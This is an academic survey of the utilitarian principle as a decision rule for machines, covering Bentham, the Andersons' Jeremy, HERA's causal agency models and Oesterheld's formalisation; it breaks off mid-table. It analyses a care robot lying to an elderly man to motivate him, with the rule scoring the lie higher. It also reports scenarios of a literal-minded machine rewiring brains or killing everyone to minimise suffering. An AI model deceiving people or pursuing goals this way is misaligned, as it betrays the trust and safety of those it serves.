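# The utilitarian principle as a decision rule for autonomous agents

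## What the utilitarian principle says and how it came to machines

The utilitarian principle permits an agent to take an option if and only if no available alternative has greater total utility. Utility is a number that represents how good or bad an option's consequences are, counting everyone affected. The rule comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. In the early 2000s, researchers began to write the rule into software as part of machine ethics, which studies how machines themselves can behave acceptably towards people.

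*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a robot assistant in the dayroom of an assisted-living home. One resident asks it for the television remote so that she can watch *The View*, while another wants the remote for *The Price Is Right*. The robot can give the remote to the first resident, give it to the second, or keep it and leave the television off. To apply the utilitarian principle, it needs a total for each option that covers both residents and anyone else in the room whom the choice affects. It may then take any option with the highest total.

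In the Andersons' story, the robot gives the remote to Edna and explains to Ruth that this is fair because Ruth saw her favourite show the day before. This reasoning is not utilitarian. A robot that followed the utilitarian principle might well also give Edna the remote, but it would count the previous day's viewing only if that affected what happens from now on, for instance because Ruth would enjoy the programme less on a second morning in a row.

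Philosophers describe the verdicts of such a rule with three terms. An option is permissible if the rule allows it and forbidden if it does not, and a permissible option is obligatory if it is the only one. Suppose the total is highest when Edna gets the remote, lower but still above zero when Ruth gets it, and below zero when the set stays off. Giving it to Edna is then obligatory, and the other two options are forbidden. If Ruth's total rose to equal Edna's, both handovers would be permissible and neither obligatory, and the robot could toss a coin. "Forbidden" is stricter here than in ordinary speech. In the first case, giving the remote to Ruth does more good than harm, but the rule still forbids it because a better option is available.

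Bentham's wording was looser on this point. In the *Principles of Morals and Legislation* he calls an action conformable to utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to diminish it. He adds that we ought to perform such an action, or at least have no duty to avoid it, which comes close to the modern pair of obligatory and permissible. But his test applies to one action at a time, so handing the remote to Ruth would pass. Comparing an action with its alternatives is a further requirement, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists maximising as a feature of classical utilitarianism separate from the adding up.

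### The parts of the theory

In the online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism*, Chappell and co-authors identify four elements that all utilitarian theories share. A person can accept some of these elements and reject others.

Consequentialism is the view that only the value of the outcome ultimately matters morally. On this view, breaking a promise is usually bad because it usually has bad results, but it is not wrong in itself. If the robot had promised Ruth the remote, breaking the promise would matter only because of effects such as her disappointment or the residents' loss of trust in what the robot tells them afterwards.

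Welfarism narrows down which features of an outcome have value. They are the welfare of the individuals in it, meaning how well life goes for each of them, and nothing else. An egalitarian who thinks inequality bad even where it harms nobody rejects welfarism, and so does someone who gives weight to a forest or a painting beyond what it does for anyone's life. (Theories differ on what welfare consists in; the classical utilitarians took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain.)

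Utilitarians take impartiality to mean that a given quantity of welfare is equally valuable whoever has it, regardless of their nationality, sex, species or the century in which they live. The robot therefore may not favour the resident whose family pays for the better room. Prioritarians, for example, hold a different conception of impartiality, giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, whoever they are.

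The last element, aggregationism, is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. Bentham had applied this idea to politics when he called the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is the sum of its members' interests.

The utilitarian principle requires a machine only to look at consequences, add up their utilities and compare the totals. Whoever assigns the utilities determines whether they measure welfare and whether they count Ruth and Edna alike, so a program could follow the rule exactly with numbers that no utilitarian would accept. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, likewise says that the agent tries to maximise the utility function it is given, while the designer is responsible for the choice of function and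 for the way the agent works out consequences.

Utilitarians also differ over what the rule evaluates. Act utilitarians apply the test to each action, while rule utilitarians apply it to sets of rules and consider an action right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted or followed them. In the dayroom, an act-utilitarian robot works out the totals for that morning. A rule-utilitarian robot might find that "residents take turns" is the best general rule for the home and follow it even on a morning when breaking it would give slightly more pleasure. The fairness that the Andersons' robot cites could therefore be justified indirectly on utilitarian grounds.

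The difference between act and rule utilitarianism has higher stakes in Bench-Capon's model of a community of software agents, based on Aesop's ant and grasshopper. In summer an agent can work, which builds up a stock of food, or play. In winter an agent that played must ask a worker for food, and dies if the worker refuses. A worker has enough to give some away, but misses a feast if it does. Judged as a single act, giving looks clearly right, since a life outweighs a feast. Rule-utilitarian reasoning makes the answer less obvious. Feeding an agent that played condones its breach of a norm that keeps the community alive, because all the agents would starve if none of them worked.

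Chappell and co-authors deny that rule utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, because its defenders, including Brad Hooker, argue for it as an impartial justification of plausible moral rules rather than from a commitment to the best outcome. Machine ethicists have generally programmed act utilitarianism, so this report need not settle that question. Act utilitarianism compares the total utility of each option in a given situation.

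### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right or wrong, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose its acts. A principle can be correct as a criterion without being a good decision procedure. Chappell and co-authors illustrate this with a comparison from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Golfers plan their shots without calculating forces, even though the laws of physics determine how the ball flies. Similarly, the utilitarian principle could be the true standard for actions even if people meet that standard better by relying on habits such as honesty.

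After setting out his method for calculating pleasures and pains, Bentham remarked that one should not expect it to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". He thought people could keep it in view, and that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the method. Bench-Capon quotes the remark against critics who mistake the utilitarian criterion of right action for a decision procedure, and so object that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act for every person.

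A utilitarian who relies on good habits in this sense may behave like a rule utilitarian, but the two disagree about what makes an act right. A rule utilitarian thinks an act is right because it conforms to the best rules. Someone who follows rules of thumb in practice but still thinks the consequences of an act make it right is a "multi-level" utilitarian, and treats the rules as a fairly reliable way to find right acts.

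Most utilitarians are multi-level in this sense. Chappell and co-authors know of no one who has defended using the principle as both a criterion and an everyday procedure. Constant calculation invites error and can leave a person unable to decide anything, so a robot that computes totals before it hands over a remote is doing what utilitarians advise people not to do. How far their reasons apply to machines is a separate question, and the first people to program the principle were rather optimistic about machines using it.

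### From Bentham's calculus to Jeremy

Bentham left something close to an algorithm for evaluating an act. He starts with one person whose interests the act affects, adds up the values of the pleasures it produces for that person, both the immediate ones and those that follow from them, does the same for the pains, and takes the balance. He then repeats this for every other person concerned and sums the balances. The value of a single pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham also considers two properties of the act: fecundity, the chance that a sensation it produces leads to more of the same kind, and purity, the chance that the sensation does not lead to the opposite kind. The last factor is extent, the number of people affected.

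The Andersons took this up in the mid-2000s. Their formula reads:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over each affected individual

The machine computes this total for every available action, and the right action is the one with the highest total. The calculation includes four of Bentham's seven circumstances: intensity and duration directly, certainty as probability, and extent by summing over everyone affected. It omits nearness in time, which is easy to defend, since a pleasure next year matters less than one today only insofar as it is less certain to come. Fecundity and purity have no terms of their own, so whoever enters the estimates has to include the later effects.

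They also built a program named Jeremy, after Bentham. The project list on their website, Machine Ethics, dates it to a 2004 workshop. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy as using a simplified version of the formula that omits duration. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, picks one of five grades from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and marks the effect as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for each person and each action. The program turns the grades into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and displays the action with the largest sum. If actions tie, it displays them all and treats them as equally correct.

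These invented entries show how the dayroom might look on Jeremy's scales. Edna would very likely find her programme very pleasurable, and Ruth would very likely find hers somewhat pleasurable. Whoever misses her programme is somewhat likely to be mildly displeased. If the set stays off, both women are very likely to be mildly displeased.

| Option | Ruth | Edna | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote to Ruth | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.3 |
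| Remote to Edna | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Television off | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −1.6 |

Edna gets the remote. If Ruth's enjoyment were one grade higher, at "very pleasurable", her option would also come to 1.1, and Jeremy would display both. Adding duration would change nothing if each pleasure and disappointment lasted an hour, but it matters when a short, intense pleasure is weighed against a long, mild one.

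The utilitarian principle appeals to programmers because a program only has to total the utility of each option and return the option with the highest total. Once it has the numbers, no step requires judgment. Theories with several rules or duties are harder to program because two rules can conflict, and the program then needs some other way to decide between them. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute refers to the "inherently algorithmic nature" of consequentialism and cites the Andersons' work as the demonstration.

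Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, because it does the arithmetic exactly where people estimate, has no friends to favour, and can consider every possible action. But they added that the machine needs the same data a person would need. In the dayroom, the arithmetic is easy, and the result depends on whether Ruth's pleasure is a 1 or a 2.

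### Plural duties and HERA

The Andersons wanted an ethical theory for machines to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version that Jeremy implements, met the first three requirements but failed the fourth, chiefly because it could permit killing one person to save five. They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who had proposed seven prima facie duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross had offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons set out to have a machine learn the answer from cases on which ethicists agree.

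Anderson and Anderson give a medical example in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. A patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, risking complications that are unlikely to be severe. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to persuade him. The Andersons score each action from −2 to +2 on three duties: respect for autonomy, preventing harm and promoting welfare. Accepting scores +2, −1 and −1, for a total of 0, while trying again scores −1, +1 and +1, for a total of 1. A program that simply added the scores would have the doctor try again, but according to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the patient's decision. Their learning program, MedEthEx, instead derived a principle from four of the eighteen possible cases, and that principle gave the right answer in the other fourteen. Under it, the doctor should challenge the patient's decision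 only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

In 2010 the Andersons reported that they had programmed a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. They believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), a published conversation with Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, Susan Anderson still held that every duty is prima facie rather than absolute.

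Other researchers continued to use the utilitarian principle. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed sixty papers on ethical principles in computer science and found utilitarianism among the most discussed. They list seven works that apply it, including the Andersons' 2004 paper and a 2019 paper by Lindner and colleagues. Unlike the programmers, they attribute its popularity to its being an old and famous theory that researchers have heard of.

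Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel introduced Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents (HERA) in 2017, and Robert Mattmüller later worked on it with them. They wrote several principles, including the utilitarian one, in the same logical language, so that a robot can test an option against each and may get different verdicts. The Andersons had instead picked one theory at a time, first with Jeremy and then with Ross. HERA's utilities are also more abstract than Jeremy's, because they are numbers attached to consequences and need not measure pleasure.

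## The rule written formally

HERA tests options against a small logical description of the situation, which Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel call a causal agency model in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. They try it out on three moral dilemmas. In the first, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is about to run over five people. A bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead.

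### The parts of a causal agency model

The model has six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W). A is the set of actions. The bystander has two, so the trolley model contains a1 for throwing the switch and a2 for refraining. Refraining needs its own variable because "not a1" would not identify a single action in a model with three or more.

C is the set of consequences, each of which either holds or does not once the agent has chosen. In the trolley model, c1 means that the one person on the sidetrack dies, and c2 means that the five people on the main track die. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬c2 means that the five survive. Because consequences do not come in degrees, a modeller who wants to distinguish a bruise from a broken leg has to enter them as separate consequences.

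F contains a structural equation for each consequence, which fixes when it holds. The trolley needs two:

c1 := a1

c2 := ¬a1

If the bystander throws the switch, the one person dies; otherwise, the five die. Equations can also refer to other consequences, so a modeller can write causal chains. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of a reading lamp. The light comes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the person can read if the light is on. The state of the bulb is a background variable, a fact outside the agent's control. The original model had no such variables, but later versions added them. HERA does not allow circular chains, so the program can work out whether the light is on, then whether anyone can read, and in the same way give every consequence in a model a definite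 truth value.

For each action, I lists what the agent intends. The list must include the action itself and may otherwise include only consequences that the action influences. For throwing the switch, it contains a1 and ¬c2, because the bystander intends to throw the switch and to save the five. The death of the one person is not on the list, although the bystander foresees it.

The function u assigns a whole number, positive or negative, to actions and consequences. In the trolley model, c1 has utility −1 and c2 has −5, while ¬c1 has +1 and ¬c2 has +5, so the size of each number is the number of lives involved. HERA uses these values without deriving them.

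W is the set of options. An option makes exactly one action true and the others false, and the structural equations then determine everything else. The bystander has two options, one for each action.

### Definition 5 and the trolley

Lindner and colleagues state the utilitarian principle in their fifth definition. For any option w, the program collects everything in C that holds under w, including negations such as "the five do not die". It adds up the utilities of these facts. Option w is permissible if and only if, for every available alternative w′,

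(sum of the utilities of what holds under w) ≥ (sum of the utilities of what holds under w′)

If the bystander throws the switch, a1 is true. By the first equation c1 is then true, and by the second c2 is false, so the facts to count are c1 and ¬c2. Their utilities sum to −1 + 5 = 4. If the bystander refrains, a1 is false, the one person lives and the five die. The utilities of ¬c1 and c2 sum to 1 − 5 = −4. Since 4 is greater than −4, throwing the switch is obligatory and refraining is forbidden.

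### The boat and the care robot

In the second dilemma, an overweight boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person on board into the sea, that person drowns but the three other passengers live. It would be a mistake to reuse the trolley's equations here, because the biggest person dies whatever the crew does. Lindner and colleagues use three consequences instead: the boat sinks (c1), the biggest person dies (c2), and the three others die (c3). The boat sinks if the crew does not act. The biggest person dies if the crew throws them overboard or the boat sinks, and the others die if the boat sinks:

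c1 := ¬a1

c2 := a1 ∨ c1

c3 := c1

The sign ∨ means "or". The utilities again count lives, and the sinking has no utility apart from the deaths it leads to.

In the third dilemma, a care robot in the home of Mr. Smith, an elderly man, is supposed to persuade him to exercise and eat well. He is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The lie works, and the model represents this as a chain of four consequences: the lie gives Mr. Smith a false belief, the belief motivates him, the motivation leads him to exercise, and the exercise keeps him healthy. The false belief has utility −1, health has +5 and ill health has −5. The remaining facts have no stated utility and count as 0 here.

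| Option | Facts that carry utility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the biggest person overboard | biggest person dies (−1), three others live (+3) | 2 |
| Let the boat sink | biggest person dies (−1), three others die (−3) | −4 |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | false belief (−1), health (+5) | 4 |
| Do not lie | ill health (−5) | −5 |

In both cases, as with the trolley, the rule permits acting and forbids refraining. The biggest person's death appears in both rows for the boat, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Lying scores much higher than honesty. If the false belief were ten times as bad, at −10, lying would score −5 and tie with honesty. The rule would forbid the lie only if the false belief were worse than that.

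Lindner and colleagues mention that someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself can attach the −1 to the action a1 instead of to the false belief. Definition 5 adds up only consequences, so the total for lying then excludes the −1 and rises to 5. A modeller who wants the utilitarian rule to count the badness of lying has to enter it as a consequence.

### Ties and lists of bad options

In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney describe a trolley case with one person on each track. Each death has utility −1 and each survival +1. Pulling the lever saves the first person and kills the second, for a total of 1 − 1 = 0, and refraining gives −1 + 1 = 0. Because the totals are equal, both options are permissible and neither is obligatory.

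When two actions tie, the agent cannot use the rule to choose between them, and in a robot this can be a practical problem. Winfield (2025) recounts an experiment with small robots, two of which played people heading towards danger while a third tried to stop them. The rescuer dithered on many runs. On one, it could easily have reached the second "person", but both fell into a hole. The rescuer followed a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not let a human come to harm, but a utilitarian robot would face the same tie. If each life saved counts as +1 and each life lost as −1, either rescue totals 0 and losing both people totals −2. The rule therefore forbids delaying until both are lost, but the robot still needs some way to pick one rescue and stay with it.

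Under Definition 5, an agent in HERA always has a permissible option. Lindner and Bentzen require the sets of actions and consequences to be finite, and a finite list of totals always has a highest one. The option with the highest total is permissible even if its outcome is terrible. Suppose the trolley model counted only deaths and gave survival a utility of 0. The totals would be −1 for throwing the switch and −5 for refraining, so the rule would permit throwing the switch and forbid refraining.

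The verdict also depends on which options the modeller lists. Suppose the bystander could instead derail the empty trolley and hurt nobody. That option would total 1 + 5 = 6, so throwing the switch, which was obligatory, would become forbidden. Adding an option can make a permissible option forbidden, but it can never make a forbidden option permissible, because the better option that ruled it out is still on the list.

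### Ever better options

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose an agent can name any whole number, a hospital then receives that many pounds, and each pound adds 1 to the total. Naming a million is forbidden because naming a million and one would be better. The same argument rules out every other number, and naming no number is worse than naming a million, so the rule forbids every option.

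This can happen even when the totals are bounded. If they run ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, they approach 1 but never reach it. The rule forbids each option because the next is slightly better, even when the difference is too small for anyone to notice.

HERA's original utilities exclude the second kind of series because they are whole numbers, and any set of whole numbers with a ceiling has a highest member. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a version that allows any real number as a utility, so only the finite list of actions excludes such a series. A programmer can always shorten an endless list, for example by capping the hospital's gift at a million pounds, but naming a million then becomes obligatory only because the programmer chose that cap.

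### What plays no part in the total

Definition 5 adds up the utilities of the facts that hold under the structural equations. Nothing else in the model affects the result. Suppose the bystander at the switch hates the person on the sidetrack and throws the switch to kill them. The intention list then contains c1 instead of ¬c2, but throwing the switch still has a total utility of 4 and is still obligatory.

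How an action brings about its consequences makes no difference either, as long as the consequences are the same. In the care-robot model, Mr. Smith's false belief is the means by which he becomes healthy. If the equations were changed so that the robot's words motivated him directly and the false belief was only a by-product, the same consequences would hold and lying would still total 4. By contrast, HERA's version of the principle of double effect forbids the original lie because the false belief is a means to the good result.

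HERA also distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. An action counts as a cause of a consequence if both hold and the consequence would not have held without the action. By this test, pulling the lever in the one-against-one trolley case causes the second person's death. Refraining causes nothing, because its variable, a2, appears in none of the structural equations. If the program sets a2 to false and leaves a1, the variable for pulling the lever, false as well, the first person still dies. HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids causing any bad consequence, and Lindner and Möllney show that it forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining. The utilitarian rule permits both options because the two deaths count the same.

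*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, extends HERA's principles to whole plans. It says explicitly that, under the utilitarian principle, the agent ought to bring about the best situation "regardless of what the agent causes and intends". A utilitarian would agree, since a person dies whether the agent kills them or lets them die. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel were uneasy about robots that only optimise, because such robots might cause considerable harm for the sake of a good total. This is partly why they keep several principles in the HERA library. When the principles disagree, a robot can hesitate and ask a person what to do.

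### The same rule as an answer-set program

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, instead wrote act utilitarianism in answer-set programming, in which the programmer writes facts and logical rules and a solver works out which conclusions follow. In essence, their encoding makes an act impermissible if some other act has a greater weight, and permissible if the program cannot show it to be impermissible.

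When all the weights are ordinary numbers, this test is equivalent to Definition 5, because an act with no heavier rival is at least as heavy as every rival. The tests differ when the program cannot derive a weight for an act. No rival then counts as heavier, so the act is permissible by default.

Berreby and colleagues calculate the weight of an act by adding up the weights of all the events it leads to. To weigh each event, they multiply the number of people involved by a weight for that group of people and a weight for the value or right at stake, then subtract the bad products from the good ones.

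Their test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a terrible disease. Out of every 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The other patients stay as they were. If a cure counts as +1 and a death as −1, the weights are −5, 5 and 20, and the rule permits only Gamma. Of Gamma's 50 cures, 30 depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. As in HERA, this does not affect the total.

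The same program includes other principles, which give different verdicts. One, close to Bentham's own wording, permits any act whose good consequences at least equal its bad ones, so it allows Beta as well as Gamma. Another, a code of conduct that prohibits killing, forbids all three treatments and leaves the doctor with no permissible choice. This cannot happen under the utilitarian rule when the list of options is finite.

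Berreby and colleagues then replaced the value of helpfulness with a right to life, without changing the utilitarian rule. Under their definition of a right, an event that involves people and does not violate the right counts as good, so patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged now add to its weight. Alpha's weight is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta's is 50 and Gamma's is 40. The rule now permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest patients but also cures the fewest.

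The code by Berreby and colleagues forbids an act only if another has a strictly greater weight, so two acts that tie for the greatest weight are both permissible, as in HERA. The code therefore does not guarantee a unique permissible action, although Berreby and colleagues say that principles that compare acts in this way yield one.

The encodings differ more deeply in what they count toward the total. HERA counts every fact that holds under an option, whether or not the agent caused it, so refraining at the switch gets −4. Berreby and colleagues count only the events that an act leads to. If a programmer entered the trolley case literally, throwing the switch would weigh −1 for the death it causes. Refraining would lead to nothing and weigh 0, so the program would forbid throwing the switch. The programmer would have to enter the rescue of the five as a separate event caused by the switch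 to get the usual utilitarian answer. The doctor's case avoids this problem because giving no treatment is not an option.

### Who builds the model, and who is missing from it

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people must build each causal agency model by hand. They partly relaxed this requirement by letting a robot revise its beliefs about utilities as it observes what people praise and condemn, but they left causal knowledge for future work. Nallur's (2020) survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also criticizes the approach because the agent cannot change its causal graph when it meets new information or a new environment.

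People also make mistakes when they build models. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that runs a reimplementation of HERA. During a fire in the dark, the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. Turning on the lights has utility −1 because it uses electricity, and getting people to safety has utility +10. The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. It did not, because they had chosen the principle of double effect, and the lights had negative utility and were a means to the rescue.

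The utilitarian rule would have given the answer the designers wanted. Turning on the lights and evacuating totals 10 − 1 = 9, turning on the lights alone totals −1, and the other two options total 0. But the rule is just as vulnerable to a different omission. If the designers had forgotten to specify that people need light to find their way out, evacuating in the dark would have totalled 10, one point more than the correct answer, and the rule would have required the house to send people out through unlit rooms.

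A model that is right for one situation can also be wrong for the next. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a system that switches off lights to save energy. Darkness has a utility of −10 in the evening, when people want to see, and 0 at night, when they are asleep. Saving electricity adds +1, so switching off the lights totals −9 in the evening and +1 at night. Their software changes the utilities when the context changes, but someone still has to specify the contexts and the utilities for each.

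The original causal agency model also doesn't represent people, only facts such as "the five die". In the care-robot case, the lie gives Mr. Smith a false belief and improves his health, so the same person is harmed and helped. If the lie had improved a neighbour's health instead, the utilities could have been the same, and lying would still have totalled 4. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation because some ethical principles depend on whether the person who is harmed is also compensated.

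In 2018, Lindner and Bentzen added a list of the people affected and a record of whether each action or consequence affects them for better or worse. They needed these for a principle based on Immanuel Kant's demand that nobody be treated merely as a means. HERA can now represent that when a man's leg is amputated to save his life, the harm and the benefit both fall on him. Dennis and colleagues report that the current software combines all this in one model, but each principle uses only the parts relevant to it. The utilitarian principle uses the utilities and not the record of who is affected, so its total is the same whether a loss and a gain fall on one person or on two.

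## Where the utilities come from

A causal agency model already includes utilities when the program receives it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their utilitarian principle "presupposes some theory of what is good", meaning a theory that assigns utilities to consequences. In the trolley case, a modeller can assign them by counting deaths. The care robot case is harder because somebody has to decide that Mr. Smith's false belief is bad, that his health is good, and how much more one matters than the other.

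### Pleasure, desires and lists of goods

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well insofar as it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well insofar as the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that would help people flourish, adds perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human capacities excellently.

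Each theory evaluates the lie to Mr. Smith differently. For a hedonist, the false belief matters only through its effect on Mr. Smith's feelings, such as his worry that the robot will end up in the junkyard. A desire theorist needs to know whether he wants the truth. An objective-list theorist who includes knowledge can enter a −1 for the false belief without asking him anything.

The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any pleasant experiences they liked without the events happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want more than the experiences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on the welfare of AI systems, counts this in favour of both rival theories. It also describes desire theorists' objection that an item on an objective list could count as good for someone who didn't care about it at all.

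A machine also has to detect whatever the theory values. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider what might happen if a very powerful machine took each theory literally. They start with pleasure, citing neuroscience that describes it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine that maximised this gloss could alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground felt as good as anything can. If its designers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, it could fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each raising its own signal to the highest number it could. A machine whose only goal was to minimise human suffering would do best by painlessly killing everyone.

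Desires raise different problems. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no outcome satisfies them all, and different people's preferences conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine could solve both problems by rewiring people to want something easy to provide. A care-home robot can't rewire a brain, but Mr. Smith's robot could talk him out of wanting to walk to the shops. His desires would then be better satisfied, although he could do no more than before.

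Items on an objective list may be easier to observe. A robot can record how far Mr. Smith walks and how often he has visitors. Somebody still has to write the list and decide how much health is worth relative to knowledge. *Positive Alignment* suggests that the theories support one another in practice, since virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, and achieving them brings satisfaction and happiness. In the lying case, however, health and truth conflict, and the program needs a numerical value for each.

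### Oesterheld's formalisation of preference utilitarianism

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tries to define welfare without leaving anything for a modeller to fill in by hand. He bases the definition on preferences rather than pleasure, and defends that choice in *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, a companion text on the website Reducing Suffering. He doubts that anyone can define pleasure for arbitrary agents without referring to those agents' preferences. He also thinks preference utilitarianism can answer objections of the form "the machine would do X, and nobody wants X", because a machine that satisfies preferences will not do X if nobody wants it.

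Earlier formal versions of utilitarianism in economics, notably John Harsanyi's, start from a list of agents and their utility functions. In the physical world there is no such list, so Oesterheld asks which objects have preferences and what those preferences are. He works in a simplified world, a cellular automaton. It consists of cells, each in one of finitely many states, and a fixed rule that determines the world's next state from its present one. A structure, str, is a pattern on a finite set of cells. A history, h, is the whole sequence of the world's states from the beginning. A utility function, u, assigns a number to each possible history.

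To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld treats each utility function as a hypothesis about the goal of whoever might have chosen that structure. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the probability of the hypothesis:

P(u | str at time i) = P(str at time i | u) × P(u) / P(str at time i)

The term P(str at time i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure. It is high if the structure serves u well and few others would serve it as well. It is low for goals that almost any structure would advance. For example, entropy, a measure of disorder, increases with or without a given animal, so its increase is poor evidence that the animal aims to increase it. P(u) is how plausible the goal is before one looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it lower for utility functions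 that take longer to describe. Otherwise one could explain any object by an elaborate goal tailored to what it does.

For example, suppose 20 structures could occupy a certain place, and consider two hypotheses about the one that does, that it aims at warmth and that it aims at nothing. Aiming at nothing means having a utility function with the same value for every history. All 20 structures serve that aim equally well, so each has a probability of 1/20 = 0.05 under that hypothesis. Suppose also that this structure has a probability of 0.4 if the aim is warmth, and that the prior probabilities are 0.2 for warmth and 0.8 for nothing. The products are 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for warmth and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for nothing, so the posterior probability of the warmth hypothesis is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds.

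The structure's welfare is the sum of the values that all the utility functions give to the history, each weighted by its probability:

welfare of str at time i = Σ P(u | str at time i) × u(h), summed over all utility functions u

If the warmth function rates a history at 9 and the indifferent function rates it at 0, the structure's welfare is ⅔ × 9 = 6. In a colder history that the warmth function rates at 3, the structure's welfare is 2. The utilitarian total is the sum of every structure's welfare at every time step, and the best history is the one with the highest total.

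This definition includes no test of life or consciousness. A rock gets a term in the sum like everything else, but if its most probable utility function is the indifferent one, that term hardly varies between histories. Oesterheld regards the absence of a test as an advantage. In the companion text he argues that any sharp threshold, such as one for intelligence, would treat two nearly identical creatures very differently if they fell on opposite sides of it.

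One objection to Oesterheld's definition draws on the philosopher Chris Heathwood's view, reported in *AI Wellbeing*, that only genuine attraction to something contributes to welfare, and that a mere disposition to bring it about does not. On that view a thermostat has no stake in the temperature of the room, however well the hypothesis of a goal explains its construction, whereas Oesterheld's definition would give it one. Oesterheld acknowledges the related risk that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories.

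It is also doubtful that the definition rules out rewiring people. Those alive before the change may strongly prefer a history without it, and their terms count against it. But the total covers all time steps, so if the rewired people last much longer, their satisfaction could outweigh the earlier objections. People's objections to rewiring therefore protect them only while the objectors contribute most of the total.

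The total may also be infinite, and two infinite totals can't be ranked. Oesterheld therefore proposes subtracting one history's series from the other's term by term. If one history adds 2 at every step and the other adds 1, both totals are infinite, but each difference is 1, so the first history is better. For some series the result depends on the order of the terms, and he allows that some histories may be incomparable.

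No computer could calculate Oesterheld's total, because it ranges over all structures and all possible utility functions, and the prior he suggests is incomputable. Applying the definition to the real world would take a description of everything down to the particles. The probability that a rational agent would choose a given structure also depends on what rational choice is, which decision theorists dispute. Oesterheld offers the definition as a first step towards a specification, and it makes the remaining choices visible by expressing them as two probability distributions instead of a modeller's list of numbers.

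### Free variables

In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) call the choices that consequentialists leave open the "free variables" of the theory. A summary on the forum LessWrong lists several. Hedonists disagree about how much value to assign to each state between pleasure and pain. Preference utilitarians disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it must actually be satisfied or the experience of satisfaction is enough. Both groups must decide how to combine different people's utilities, for instance by summing or averaging them.

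Changing one of these settings can reverse a verdict. Suppose Mr. Smith has two relevant desires: to be healthy, with strength 5, and not to be deceived about his care, with strength 6. A satisfied desire adds its strength to the total and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Lying to him makes him healthy, and he never finds out. These strengths are invented, and the model leaves out everyone else.

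| What counts | Lie | Do not lie |
|---|---|---|
| The desire is actually satisfied | 5 | 6 |
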